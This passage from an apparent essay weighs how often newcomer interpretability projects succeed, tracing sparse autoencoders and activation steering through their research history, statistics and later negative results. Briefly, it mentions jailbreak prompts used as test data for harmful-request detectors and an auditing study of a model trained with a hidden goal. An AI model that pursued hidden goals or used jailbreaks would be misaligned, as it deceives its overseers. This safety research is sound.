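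The Coda copy covers the whole list, which has 339 problems despite its title. If people had finished the remaining problems at the same rate as the first 98, about 66 problems would have existing work. That estimate is probably too high, since the first 98 include most of the simple algorithmic tasks that beginners liked.

Ignoring overlap, the figures add up to between 105 and 260 recorded projects. A true total of 1,000 would require between three and nine unrecorded projects for every recorded one. That seems possible, given how many people worked alone, took courses or gave up halfway, but nobody has shown it. The lower end of "hundreds" is much better supported than a thousand.

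### Whether the list led to the hits

Neither hit was on the list. None of the 339 problems names sparse autoencoders or steering vectors, although 45 of them are about superposition.

Nanda did describe the goal that sparse autoencoders would serve. In his introduction to the superposition problems, published in January 2023, he asked whether researchers can identify all the directions that correspond to features. But the problems that follow are mostly about building toy models and studying individual neurons. One is to pick an open question from the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, so a beginner could in principle have reached dictionary learning that way.

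Two other problems come fairly close. One is to apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations down into sums of non-negative parts, to a network that plays chess. The other is to apply dimensionality reduction to a language model's neurons and check whether the resulting directions make sense. But dimensionality reduction normally looks for fewer directions than the network has dimensions, while superposition implies that there are more, so a student who followed the second problem exactly would have looked for too few.

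The technique on the list closest to steering is activation patching, which appears in many of the problems. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the model matter for an answer. Steering uses much the same code, but the problems on the list involve editing activations only to diagnose a model, and none are about controlling one.

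These omissions fit the premise that hits are hard to pick in advance, but they weaken the case for handing out lists of problems. If only projects from the suggested problems count, there have been no hits so far, because the successes came from people working on other things. Nanda's tutorials and software could still have helped those people, but the problem list alone can't show whether they did.

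Later project lists built on the successes. Apollo Research's 2024 list opens with a long section on sparse dictionary learning, with ideas such as better starting values for training and public benchmarks. A student who took up one of these ideas was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after they had been discovered. In the formula, that student's work belongs to the research line that gives the first hit its value, and it can count as a separate attempt only at a later hit. Including every 2024 SAE project in the denominator therefore makes the original hit rate look too low.

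### Mentors and the boundary of the portfolio

The answer depends even more on whose projects count. MATS identifies one of the five authors on the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, lead author Hoagy Cunningham, as its fellow. On the steering paper, it identifies Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini as fellows, three of the seven authors. Alex Turner was the first-listed author on the steering paper, and Lee Sharkey was the last author on the autoencoder paper. MATS lists both among the mentors who returned for winter 2023–24, so both had mentored in an earlier round.

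| Whose projects count | Sparse autoencoder paper | Steering paper | Approximate number of projects | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers without an experienced mentor | Excluded, as Sharkey was a co-author | Excluded, as Turner was the first author | Probably hundreds | 0 |
| Newcomers with an experienced mentor | Included | Included | 44 to 110 at MATS | 2 |
| Everyone outside the large laboratories | Included | Included | Unknown, and much larger | 2 or more |

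If the portfolio includes only projects by unmentored newcomers, it has no hits, though the true hit rate could still be above zero. If the expected number of hits were 3, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, so a thousand unmentored projects without a hit are compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%. But a defender of open hackathons and public problem lists would have to rely entirely on future successes or on the training those activities provide.

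Mentored newcomers seem to have a much higher hit rate. They had two hits among 44 to 110 projects, or about 2% to 5%, which is ten to twenty times the 1 in 500 of the earlier example. However, this is evidence for a programme that rejected 85% of its applicants and paired the rest with mentors like Sharkey and Turner. It is also unclear how far the two hits were the newcomers' own projects. If we count only papers with a newcomer as lead author, only the sparse autoencoder paper qualifies and the rate halves.

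Counting work by everyone outside the large laboratories adds more successes. One candidate is *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others on reading and controlling concepts inside models, which had 924 citations by August 2026. Two of its 21 authors were MATS fellows. But the total number of projects must then also include those from university groups and non-profit research organisations, which employ professors and full-time engineers. A good hit rate across all these projects would support funding research outside companies, but newcomers would account for only a small part of that research.

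The two papers came from supervised teams, so they can't by themselves justify a thousand unsupervised projects. The one valid link between supervised successes and unsupervised projects is that the latter may help people get into supervised work. Aidan Ewart, for instance, co-wrote the sparse autoencoder paper in 2023 without being listed as a fellow, and MATS's *Winter 2024* lists Ewart among the fellows of the next round. If many people followed a similar path, unsupervised projects would deserve part of the credit for what supervised ones achieved. Showing this would require data on where MATS fellows started, which is more than one person's career can provide.

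### The interval around two hits

Even with the boundary settled, two hits are enough to estimate the rate only very roughly. If hits are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* hits as e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!, where μ is the expected number. A 95% interval excludes values of μ that would make the observed result very surprising. At the lower limit, two or more hits would have a 2.5% chance, so 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 0.24. At the upper limit, two or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, so e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 7.2.

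If there were 1,000 projects, the hit rate was between about one in 4,100 and one in 140, a thirtyfold range. Uncertainty about the number of projects widens that range further.

| Number of projects | Hit rate from two hits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.24% to 7.2% |
| 300 | 0.67% | 0.08% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.07% | 0.008% to 0.24% |

The upper and lower limits differ by a factor of thirty, which is enough to change the answer. For the 1,000 projects in the earlier example to break even at the upper limit of 7.2 expected hits, each hit would have to speed up a 100-person line of research by about four months. At the lower limit, each hit would have to speed it up by more than ten years. Two observed hits are compatible with both limits, but a speedup of four months seems achievable for a good idea, while one of more than ten years is absurd.

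The calculation also assumes that the hits were independent and that every project had the same small chance of success, but neither assumption is quite right. Both techniques treat directions in activation space as meaningful, so a common cause, such as the growing popularity of that view around 2022, may have made both more likely. If successes tend to cluster, two of them provide less information than two independent ones would, and the interval should be wider.

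A more serious problem, which also weakened the 17-to-1 ratio earlier, is that people picked this field after seeing its hits. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody would have made this argument about a field with fewer than two successes. Seeing at least two is then guaranteed, and the only information left is that there were exactly two instead of three or more. That still rules out very high rates, and the upper limit only drops from 7.2 to about 6.9. But someone who only hears about successful fields can't set a lower limit, because even if the expected number of hits were only 0.01, more than 99% of the fields that reached two hits would have exactly two.

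The real situation is less extreme, and people who were watching interpretability before either success can put more weight on the lower limit.

### Fixing the criterion in advance

The number of hits also depends on the definition of a hit, which is easy to adjust. If a hit needs 1,000 citations by August 2026, the sparse autoencoder paper is the only one from these MATS rounds. A threshold of 500 adds *Representation Engineering* and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a follow-up with 671 citations to the original steering paper. The follow-up finds steering vectors by averaging over many pairs of examples. A threshold of 400 adds the original steering paper, which has 475 citations. That makes four hits, but three of them are closely related work on finding and using directions in a model.

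Citations are also a poor measure of usefulness. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, a paper from the winter 2023–24 round, tested three published explanations of how a model performs a task and found that two of them failed even on ordinary inputs. It had two citations, but a negative result like that can save other researchers a lot of time without starting a line of research.

A better test would fix the list of projects and the definition of a hit before anyone knows the results. The organisers could register every project at the start, including the ones people later abandon, and record who had a mentor and who proposed the idea. Three years later, raters who don't know which programme a project came from would decide whether it had become a hit. A hit could be an idea that at least 50 full-time researchers work on, most of whom had no connection with the original team. Shallow Review's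 *Sparse Coding* estimates that between 50 and 100 full-time equivalents work on that subject, so sparse autoencoders would meet the threshold. Since the threshold is partly modelled on a known success, it should apply only to projects that start after someone has written it down.

Three years is a long wait, but counting earlier would be unfair to recent work, because papers take time to appear and lines of research take longer to develop. In the MATS publication data, 26 of the 42 fellows in cohort 6.0 had published after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0 after about six months.

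Even this test wouldn't measure the rate precisely. The relative standard error in a count of rare events is about one divided by the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 50% with 95% confidence would require about 16 hits. If one project in 500 is a hit, that means registering about 8,000 projects, far more than the field is likely to run. A practical version would also count smaller successes, such as a method that five outside teams go on to use, or a correction that changes how people run an experiment. These would be common enough to compare mentored with unmentored projects within a few years, though the rate of very large hits would remain mostly guesswork.

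### Evidence from science and philanthropy

With so few hits to learn from, it makes sense to look at other fields. In 2016, Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) proposed estimating the hit rate in philanthropy in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*. The project failed for lack of grant records, but its revised plan of March 2017 is a useful model. The plan was to list the twenty largest foreign-aid funders from 1975 to 2000 and score each from 1 to 5 on how far it pursued hits instead of proven programmes. A researcher would then take five funders that pursued hits and five that preferred proven programmes. From each funder's ten largest grants, the researcher would choose two that seemed likely to have had the highest impact and two average ones. Wildeford and a colleague would rate all 40 grants without knowing who had made them.

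Rating the grants blind, and including average ones, would have guarded against a bias towards famous successes. But half the sample would have been grants chosen because they looked impressive, so Wildeford could have compared the two kinds of funder but not estimated how often either produced a hit. For newcomer projects, a random sample from a complete register would be better. Wildeford also wanted to compare the results with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, but a month of interpretability research has no equally simple benchmark.

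In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with publishing careers of at least twenty years and found that each one's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Scientists tend to produce their best-known work fairly early, but only because they publish more then. If this held for interpretability, a newcomer's first paper would be as likely as their tenth to be their most cited.

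However, Sinatra and colleagues also found stable differences between scientists. In their model, a paper's citations depend on luck multiplied by a personal factor, *Q*, that stays about the same throughout a career. Some people are therefore much more likely than others to write highly cited papers, even though luck makes it impossible to say which of their papers will succeed. That fits MATS's approach of selecting people strictly and varying the subjects. It gives less support to an open hackathon, unless the hackathon helps find people with a high *Q*.

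The sample limits what we can conclude, because everyone in it kept publishing for two decades, whereas many newcomers run one project and leave. People whose early work went badly may have left physics before they could qualify. So a beginner's typical first project may be much weaker than these physicists' first papers, even if physicists who stay do no worse in their first papers than in later ones.

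In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared the funding of Canadian university researchers with four measures of their output over four years: the number of papers, total citations, citations of the most cited paper and the number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money did only slightly better, and the gain from each additional dollar shrank as grants grew. Those whose funding increased did not reliably have more impact afterwards. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders should spread their money over more people instead of concentrating it on a few.

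The result for the best paper is the most relevant here. If large grants produced breakthroughs, their holders should at least have had much more successful top papers, and they did not. So the study supports many small grants over a few large ones. But even the smallest grants in it went to people with university posts who had persuaded a national funding council to back them. Spreading money more thinly among professors is a different decision from spreading it among people who have never done research. A newcomer project also requires an experienced researcher's attention, which a comparison of dollars leaves out and which can't be divided among a thousand beginners as easily as money can.

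## Testing the first success: sparse dictionary learning

Of the two successes, only sparse dictionary learning had newcomers as lead authors, on the 2023 paper about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But others had worked on the idea for years, and Anthropic published much the same result within weeks, so how much credit the newcomers deserve depends on who did what and when.

### Older work and Anthropic's 2022 paper

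Sparse dictionary learning is much older than large language models. In the 1990s the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain how the visual cortex might represent images. Other researchers later applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words in a language program. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) notes that Subramanian and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun decomposed the activations of a 12-layer transformer, the type of network that chatbots use. According to *Towards Monosemanticity*, Yun's team looked for fewer directions than the activations had dimensions. A dictionary that small would miss many of the features held in superposition.

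Most of the technique therefore existed by 2022, but few people had a reason to look for thousands of extra directions inside a language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave them a reason that September. The team of 16 from Anthropic and Harvard trained tiny networks to compress invented features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features if all five were active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two in superposition.

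Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could train models that don't have it, decompose an ordinary model's activations after training, or combine the two. They called the second a fairly standard dictionary learning problem, though they expected every approach to be very hard on a modern language model. Anyone who read the paper knew which approaches to try, and Anthropic's own staff went on to explore all three.

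### The interim report of December 2022

Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported results from the second route. They did the work as employees of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, so this step wasn't a newcomer project. Conjecture's policy then was to publish quick, rough findings, and the three released theirs as an interim report so that others could start using the method early.

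Their SAE computed the coefficient of direction *i* by measuring an activation vector *a* along a learned vector *w*ᵢ, adding a learned constant *b*ᵢ and replacing any negative result with zero: *f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ). The team also fixed every dictionary direction *d*ᵢ at length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the sparsity penalty (λ times the sum of the coefficients) without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the lengths and halving the coefficients.

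The case of a single direction, with true coefficient *v*, shows how the penalty produces sparsity. The value of *f* that minimises (*v* − *f*)² + λ*f* is *v* − λ/2, or zero if *v* is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak coefficients, as intended, but also makes strong ones too small. If *v* is 2 and λ is 1, for example, the SAE gives 1.5. Sharkey later listed this underestimation among the method's unsolved problems.

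To test whether such a simple network could recover real features, the team made artificial data from features they already knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the features, and added about five of them together to make each activation vector. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE received only the sums. The team then matched each true direction with the most similar learned direction and averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

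With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely. This result held when the penalty varied nearly tenfold and when the dictionary had up to eight times as many directions as there were features. It mildly surprised the three researchers, who had thought an SAE might rebuild the activations well from directions mostly unrelated to the true ones.

Readers soon pointed out that two features per dimension is an easy case, and a real language model proved much harder. The team trained one with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia and applied SAEs to its neurons. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so the team relied on indirect signs. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, because two dictionaries that both contain the true features should contain the same directions. The dictionaries agreed on the artificial data, but on the language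 model their average similarity never rose above about 0.4, so the team could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

Sharkey later suspected that these SAEs had not trained for long enough. The team had also mistakenly divided the sparsity penalty by the number of directions, so the penalty weakened as the dictionary grew, which made good settings harder to find. As Sharkey remembers it, one of the outsiders who took up the work noticed the error.

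In the report, the team also tentatively estimated that a model whose layers pass along only 256 numbers had more than 100,000 features. They wrote that, at that ratio, SAEs for the largest models might take more computing than the models themselves. Sharkey later regretted publishing the estimate because many readers ignored the warnings around it.

### Replications and the two papers of 2023

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so anyone building on the report first had to write their own. Hoagy Cunningham, Robert Huben and Logan Riggs (who also publishes as Logan Smith) reproduced parts of the report, and the code for the artificial-data experiment went online. Riggs then turned to a six-layer language model and found directions that seemed meaningful, such as one for dollar signs in mathematical typesetting.

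Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported the finished work that September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their circumstances fit the story about newcomers fairly well. Cunningham had help from MATS, Riggs had money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Ewart belonged to the Bristol AI Safety Centre. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied computing through EleutherAI, an open research group that three of the five authors were affiliated with, and OpenAI donated credits for its models. The newcomers were extending a report led by the fifth author, Sharkey, who was by then at Apollo Research and supervised the project.

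The paper's original version had three joint first authors. Huben was not one of them, but was listed first when the paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). This makes it hard to name a single newcomer who led the work.

The experiments needed little compute, with a typical training run taking less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card. The team used two public models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and mostly studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

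The researchers used other language models to score thousands of directions. They gave GPT-4 five pieces of text on which a direction was highly active, and it described what the pieces had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the direction would be on ten other pieces, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the real values. On average, SAE directions scored higher than random directions, single dimensions and the directions from two older statistical methods. But the scores of the first five directions in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, and the advantage over the older methods almost vanished in the last layer.

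The SAEs also lost a lot of the information the model uses to predict text. When the team replaced the activations at one layer of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means it became as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely options instead of 25.

Bricken and colleagues published their paper on 4 October, a few weeks after Cunningham's team. It has 24 authors, all at Anthropic, and its list of contributions includes people who worked only on infrastructure or on the interface for browsing features. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as the newcomers used in a typical run. They found that more data made the features easier to interpret. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 directions, and they examined one with 4,096 in detail.

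The language model was much smaller, with one layer and 512 neurons, but the analysis went deeper. For instance, to check whether the features were an accident of one training run, Anthropic's team trained a second model from a different random start, learned a new dictionary and matched each feature to its closest counterpart. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. This is decent evidence that SAEs pick up something real about how models process text.

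The newcomers had worked with ordinary public models with several layers, while Anthropic's paper covered a single layer in a model built for the purpose. Bricken and colleagues cite the newcomers' results, along with their own preliminary results, as reasons to hope that SAEs would work on larger models.

### How much sooner the field got SAEs

Anthropic would very probably have published on SAEs even if no newcomer had worked on them. Tristan Hume of Anthropic, who led an early version of the project that became *Towards Monosemanticity*, commented under the interim report that the company had recently been working on very similar things, also by training autoencoders on activations. Anthropic's staff also tried alternatives that worked poorly, which made an SAE the natural thing to try next. Standard dictionary learning methods overfitted, and models trained to have sparse activations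 still had neurons that responded to several unrelated things.

The two efforts were not fully independent, though. Trenton Bricken, who first built SAEs for Anthropic's project and argued for using them, commented on the interim report by Sharkey's team and reproduced some of its results. The report had itself drawn on a 2022 paper in which Bricken and others found that a related kind of autoencoder learns sparse features. It isn't clear who would have settled on SAEs, or when, without these exchanges.

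Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team "deserve credit" for focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. This suggests that the report may have helped Anthropic focus on the right approach sooner. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben (2023) wrote that both teams had followed the report's lead, but admitted not knowing how directly it had inspired Anthropic. A reader called this a case of multiple discovery, in which many teams race for easy results and no single team is essential.

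Sharkey later estimated that the report had probably added "0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress" to this line of research, or between three days and four months. People tend to overrate their own work, so a guess this modest from the lead author deserves some trust. The range spans a factor of 40, so its geometric mean, about 0.63 months, is a reasonable central value.

Shallow Review's estimate of 50 to 100 full-time researchers in the area makes it possible to turn these months into labour.

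| Acceleration | Researcher-months saved, 50 people | Researcher-months saved, 100 people | Three-month projects this would pay for, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.63 months | 32 | 63 | 21 |
| 4 months | 200 | 400 | 133 |

At the top of the range, this one success would justify the participants' time on all of the 44 to 110 interpretability projects at MATS. At the central value, it would justify the time spent on between a fifth and a half of them. Even at the top of the range, it would fall far short of justifying a thousand projects.

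This estimate is for a report by three salaried researchers. The upper end of the estimate for the newcomers' paper is probably lower, because the interim report had already described the method and the newcomers announced that it worked on language models only a few weeks before Anthropic did. They had shared some results informally before the announcement, which raises the estimate a little.

Cunningham's team also helped by being open, but others were open too. Nanda reproduced Anthropic's results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* and released code, two trained SAEs and a tutorial. Anthropic published a summary of that work alongside its own paper. So outsiders would have had something to start from in the autumn of 2023 even without Cunningham's team.

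The larger contribution may have been to increase confidence in SAEs. Two teams got similar results with different models, different amounts of data and different parts of the network, which Huben regarded as a form of replication. With only Anthropic's paper, a research manager deciding whether to move people onto SAEs would have had less evidence, since a method that works on a one-layer model might fail on a larger one. Perhaps some groups would have waited for Anthropic's results on larger models.

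Given this evidence, an acceleration of between one week and two months seems reasonable for the newcomers' paper, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. For a line of research with 100 people, that is between 25 and 200 researcher-months, enough to make up for the time spent on between 8 and 67 three-month projects. The example of 1,000 projects assumed an acceleration of two months per success, the top of this range.

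The paper also drew people into working on SAEs, partly because SAEs were cheap to train. Professionals joined too. By 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science of how they work. Whether it was good to attract all this labour depends on how useful SAEs turned out to be.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

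In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team as Nanda, published largely negative results. The team had put much of its effort into SAEs but had no good way to tell whether the work was useful, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. So they looked for a practical task on which SAEs should beat simpler tools.

The team chose to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Some prompts included a jailbreak, extra text designed to trick a model into complying. The team expected SAEs to do especially well on unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns from its training examples.

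The training set had 4,046 prompts and the validation set had 1,014. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks not in the training set. To make the task harder, the team made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by quoting a dangerous request and asking the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

The simple tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds the results. The team applied it to a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, a public Google model with 9 billion parameters. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

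SAEs did worse. A classifier that used the single best SAE direction couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 directions did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with an SAE that had the extra training. The SAEs had apparently lost information that the probes needed to work on new kinds of prompt.

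SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. Early on, one of the directions that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before the main comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from the cleaner data.

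Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods, such as looking at the ordinary texts to which a linear probe gives its highest scores, could also reveal accidental patterns and badly labelled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they wanted SAEs to win, and that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong alternative.

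Results from elsewhere were mostly disappointing too. SAEs had done poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge and at steering them, and Apollo Research found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting deception. A team at Anthropic, however, found that SAEs were slightly better at spotting attempts to misuse biology. The DeepMind study and Kantamneni's are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Still, both researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs and had good reason to hope for a better result.

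Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. They cut back their own work on improving SAEs but kept the tool for occasional use.

By December 2025 the whole team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a change described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now prefers to choose a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and check progress on a task with a measurable result. SAEs are one of the paper's main examples of what went wrong before. The researchers had spent months trying to get better reconstructions from fewer active directions, which taught them little about whether SAEs were useful.

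Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations a researcher would not have thought of, but do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. Most of the results so far fit this distinction. It makes sense because a linear probe learns from examples labelled for one concept, while an SAE learns without labels and has to divide its directions among everything in the text.

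Google DeepMind gives several examples of useful discoveries. SAEs helped show that language models have internal signals for whether they know facts about a particular person, and that they sometimes plan ahead when they write. In another study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group, who hadn't been told the goal, used SAEs to find it.

### Whether the tests were fair

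Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought Google DeepMind had tested the wrong thing. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier that used only a few of those concepts might do no better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested the general idea that classifiers are more reliable when they use fewer concepts, which turned out to be wrong. Marks was disappointed more generally by the tasks researchers had chosen, because there was often little reason to expect interpretability to help with them.

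Marks preferred tests in which a person reads the descriptions of the SAE's directions and decides which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender were correlated in its training data, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. The researchers switched off the directions that seemed to be about gender, which made the classifier rely on profession. They did not need any examples that broke the correlation. A linear probe can't easily do this, because it needs such examples to learn the difference between profession and gender.

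But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed. An ordinary search through the training data also proved to be a good alternative for finding the hidden goal. Marks thought such results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not only of SAEs, because the rival methods often didn't involve looking inside the model.

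Nanda replied that the harmful-prompt experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of mind. SAEs had many known faults, many attempts to use them had failed, and the few successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should not have been so hard. Nanda also thought that a close second place would have been fine, but that such a clear loss suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

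Marks seems right about what the main comparison can show. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they are no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should win it. But Marks's objection doesn't apply to their test of the reconstructions. If an SAE lost no information, a linear probe would do as well on its reconstruction as on the original. With their SAEs the probe did worse, which is a fault in the SAEs themselves, although a fairly small one on this task.

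The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed. Marks had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of sorting activations into groups, loosely connected to what the model was doing. That is enough for a tool that suggests ideas. The people with the most reason to be disappointed had hoped for the complete list of a model's features that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. Such a list would let someone rule out dangerous behaviour. Marks agreed that those people had a lot to rethink.

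### What people used SAEs for in 2026

Anthropic kept using SAEs. Its safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, listed SAE features among the practical tools that staff had used to investigate the model's behaviour. The report also listed two newer methods, including attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

Two months later Anthropic published a longer report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in that report, staff trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They calculated which of the SAE's features had influenced a given behaviour. The features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

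This is close to the use Nanda recommends. When a model does something strange, investigators may not know what to look for, and a list of active features gives them ideas to check. These were also real safety investigations of leading models, which are much closer to the original purpose of the research than a benchmark score is. However, Anthropic had years of experience with SAEs and could train another one with relatively little effort. Its decision to keep them shows that staff found them worth consulting, but not that they were better than the alternatives.

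A result from outside safety research does meet the higher standard. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) is about finding the same mathematical statement in two formal languages, which let a computer check proofs. The researchers compared statements by their SAE features and gave more weight to rare features, much as a search engine does with rare words. In tests with Gemma 2 9B on two pairs of languages, this method beat every alternative at every layer and dictionary size they tried.

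The method needed both the learned directions and the extra weight for rare features. Without the extra weight, SAEs did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and barely better in the other three. With the extra weight but random directions in place of learned ones, they did worse on every task. So the learned directions carry useful information that is harder to get from raw activations, at least for this purpose. This kind of task also doesn't require anyone to name the relevant concepts beforehand, which again fits Nanda's distinction.

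SAEs are therefore still of some value, but much less than people hoped in 2023, which lowers the estimate of what the newcomers contributed. If only half of the work on SAEs was worth doing, the newcomers' paper saved about 12 to 100 researcher-months instead of 25 to 200. That would offset the time spent on 4 to 33 three-month projects.

But the newcomers probably didn't make the over-investment worse. Google DeepMind published its negative results about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. If researchers needed about that long to learn the limits of SAEs no matter when they started, starting earlier also let them move on earlier.

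## Testing the second success: activation steering

Activation steering has held up better as a practical tool than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but newcomers deserve less of the credit for it. An experienced researcher came up with the best-known method, and a separate team published a similar one about a month later.

### How activation addition works

Alex Turner and colleagues developed that method in 2023 and called it activation addition. It needs only two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate activation vector for each token at every layer. To steer the model, a researcher takes these steps:

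1. Add spaces to the end of the shorter prompt until both prompts have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", token by token.
4. Multiply the difference by a number that sets the strength.
5. Run the model on a new prompt. At the chosen layer, add the scaled difference to the activations of the first few tokens, then let the run continue as usual.

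The new activation vector for each of those tokens is:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* × (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Here *h* is the ordinary activation vector for the new prompt, *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the vectors for "Love" and "Hate" at the same layer and position, and *c* is the strength. The subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share, such as being very short, and leaves the difference in meaning along with every other difference between the two words.

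Turner's team tried this on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. When they gave it the words "I hate you because", it continued "you're a coward". When they also added the "Love" minus "Hate" difference just before layer 6, with *c* = 5, it continued "you're a wonderful person".

### Results and failures on GPT-2-XL

The team described the method in a forum post in May 2023 and in a paper that August, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Most of the sample texts in the post were the best of three attempts, and the first was the best of 30, partly because the team wanted to avoid swearing. The samples make steering look somewhat more reliable than it was, so the team's measurements are better evidence.

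For the main test, the team made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the word "weddings". They added the vector at each possible layer in turn and had GPT-2-XL continue the words "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times per layer. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a word such as "bride" or "marriage", compared with about 2% without steering (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, an expanded version of the paper). This is probably close to a best case, because a story about a friend can easily turn to weddings. With single-word vectors for a range of other topics, relevant text increased by 5% to 20% for every topic except art.

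The wedding vector did little damage to the model's performance on unrelated text. It cut perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each text cut perplexity by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others. The team pointed out that nobody would prompt a model so crudely. The comparison is therefore evidence that steering does something different from inserting a word, but it doesn't show that steering is better than a good prompt. The vector also hardly changed how highly the model ranked the right word in a test of nearly 30,000 factual sentences with a word missing.

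The team also reported several failures. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the model's writing angrier, but the same words in lower case had little effect, even though the lower-case vector was not unusually small. A different wedding vector made the model write nonsense at a strength of 100, while the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000, and the team couldn't explain the difference. Adding a vector to the last tokens of a prompt, instead of the first, tended to produce ungrammatical text. The team also couldn't use a vector to give the model a conditional instruction, such as saying a special phrase whenever the word "goose" came up.

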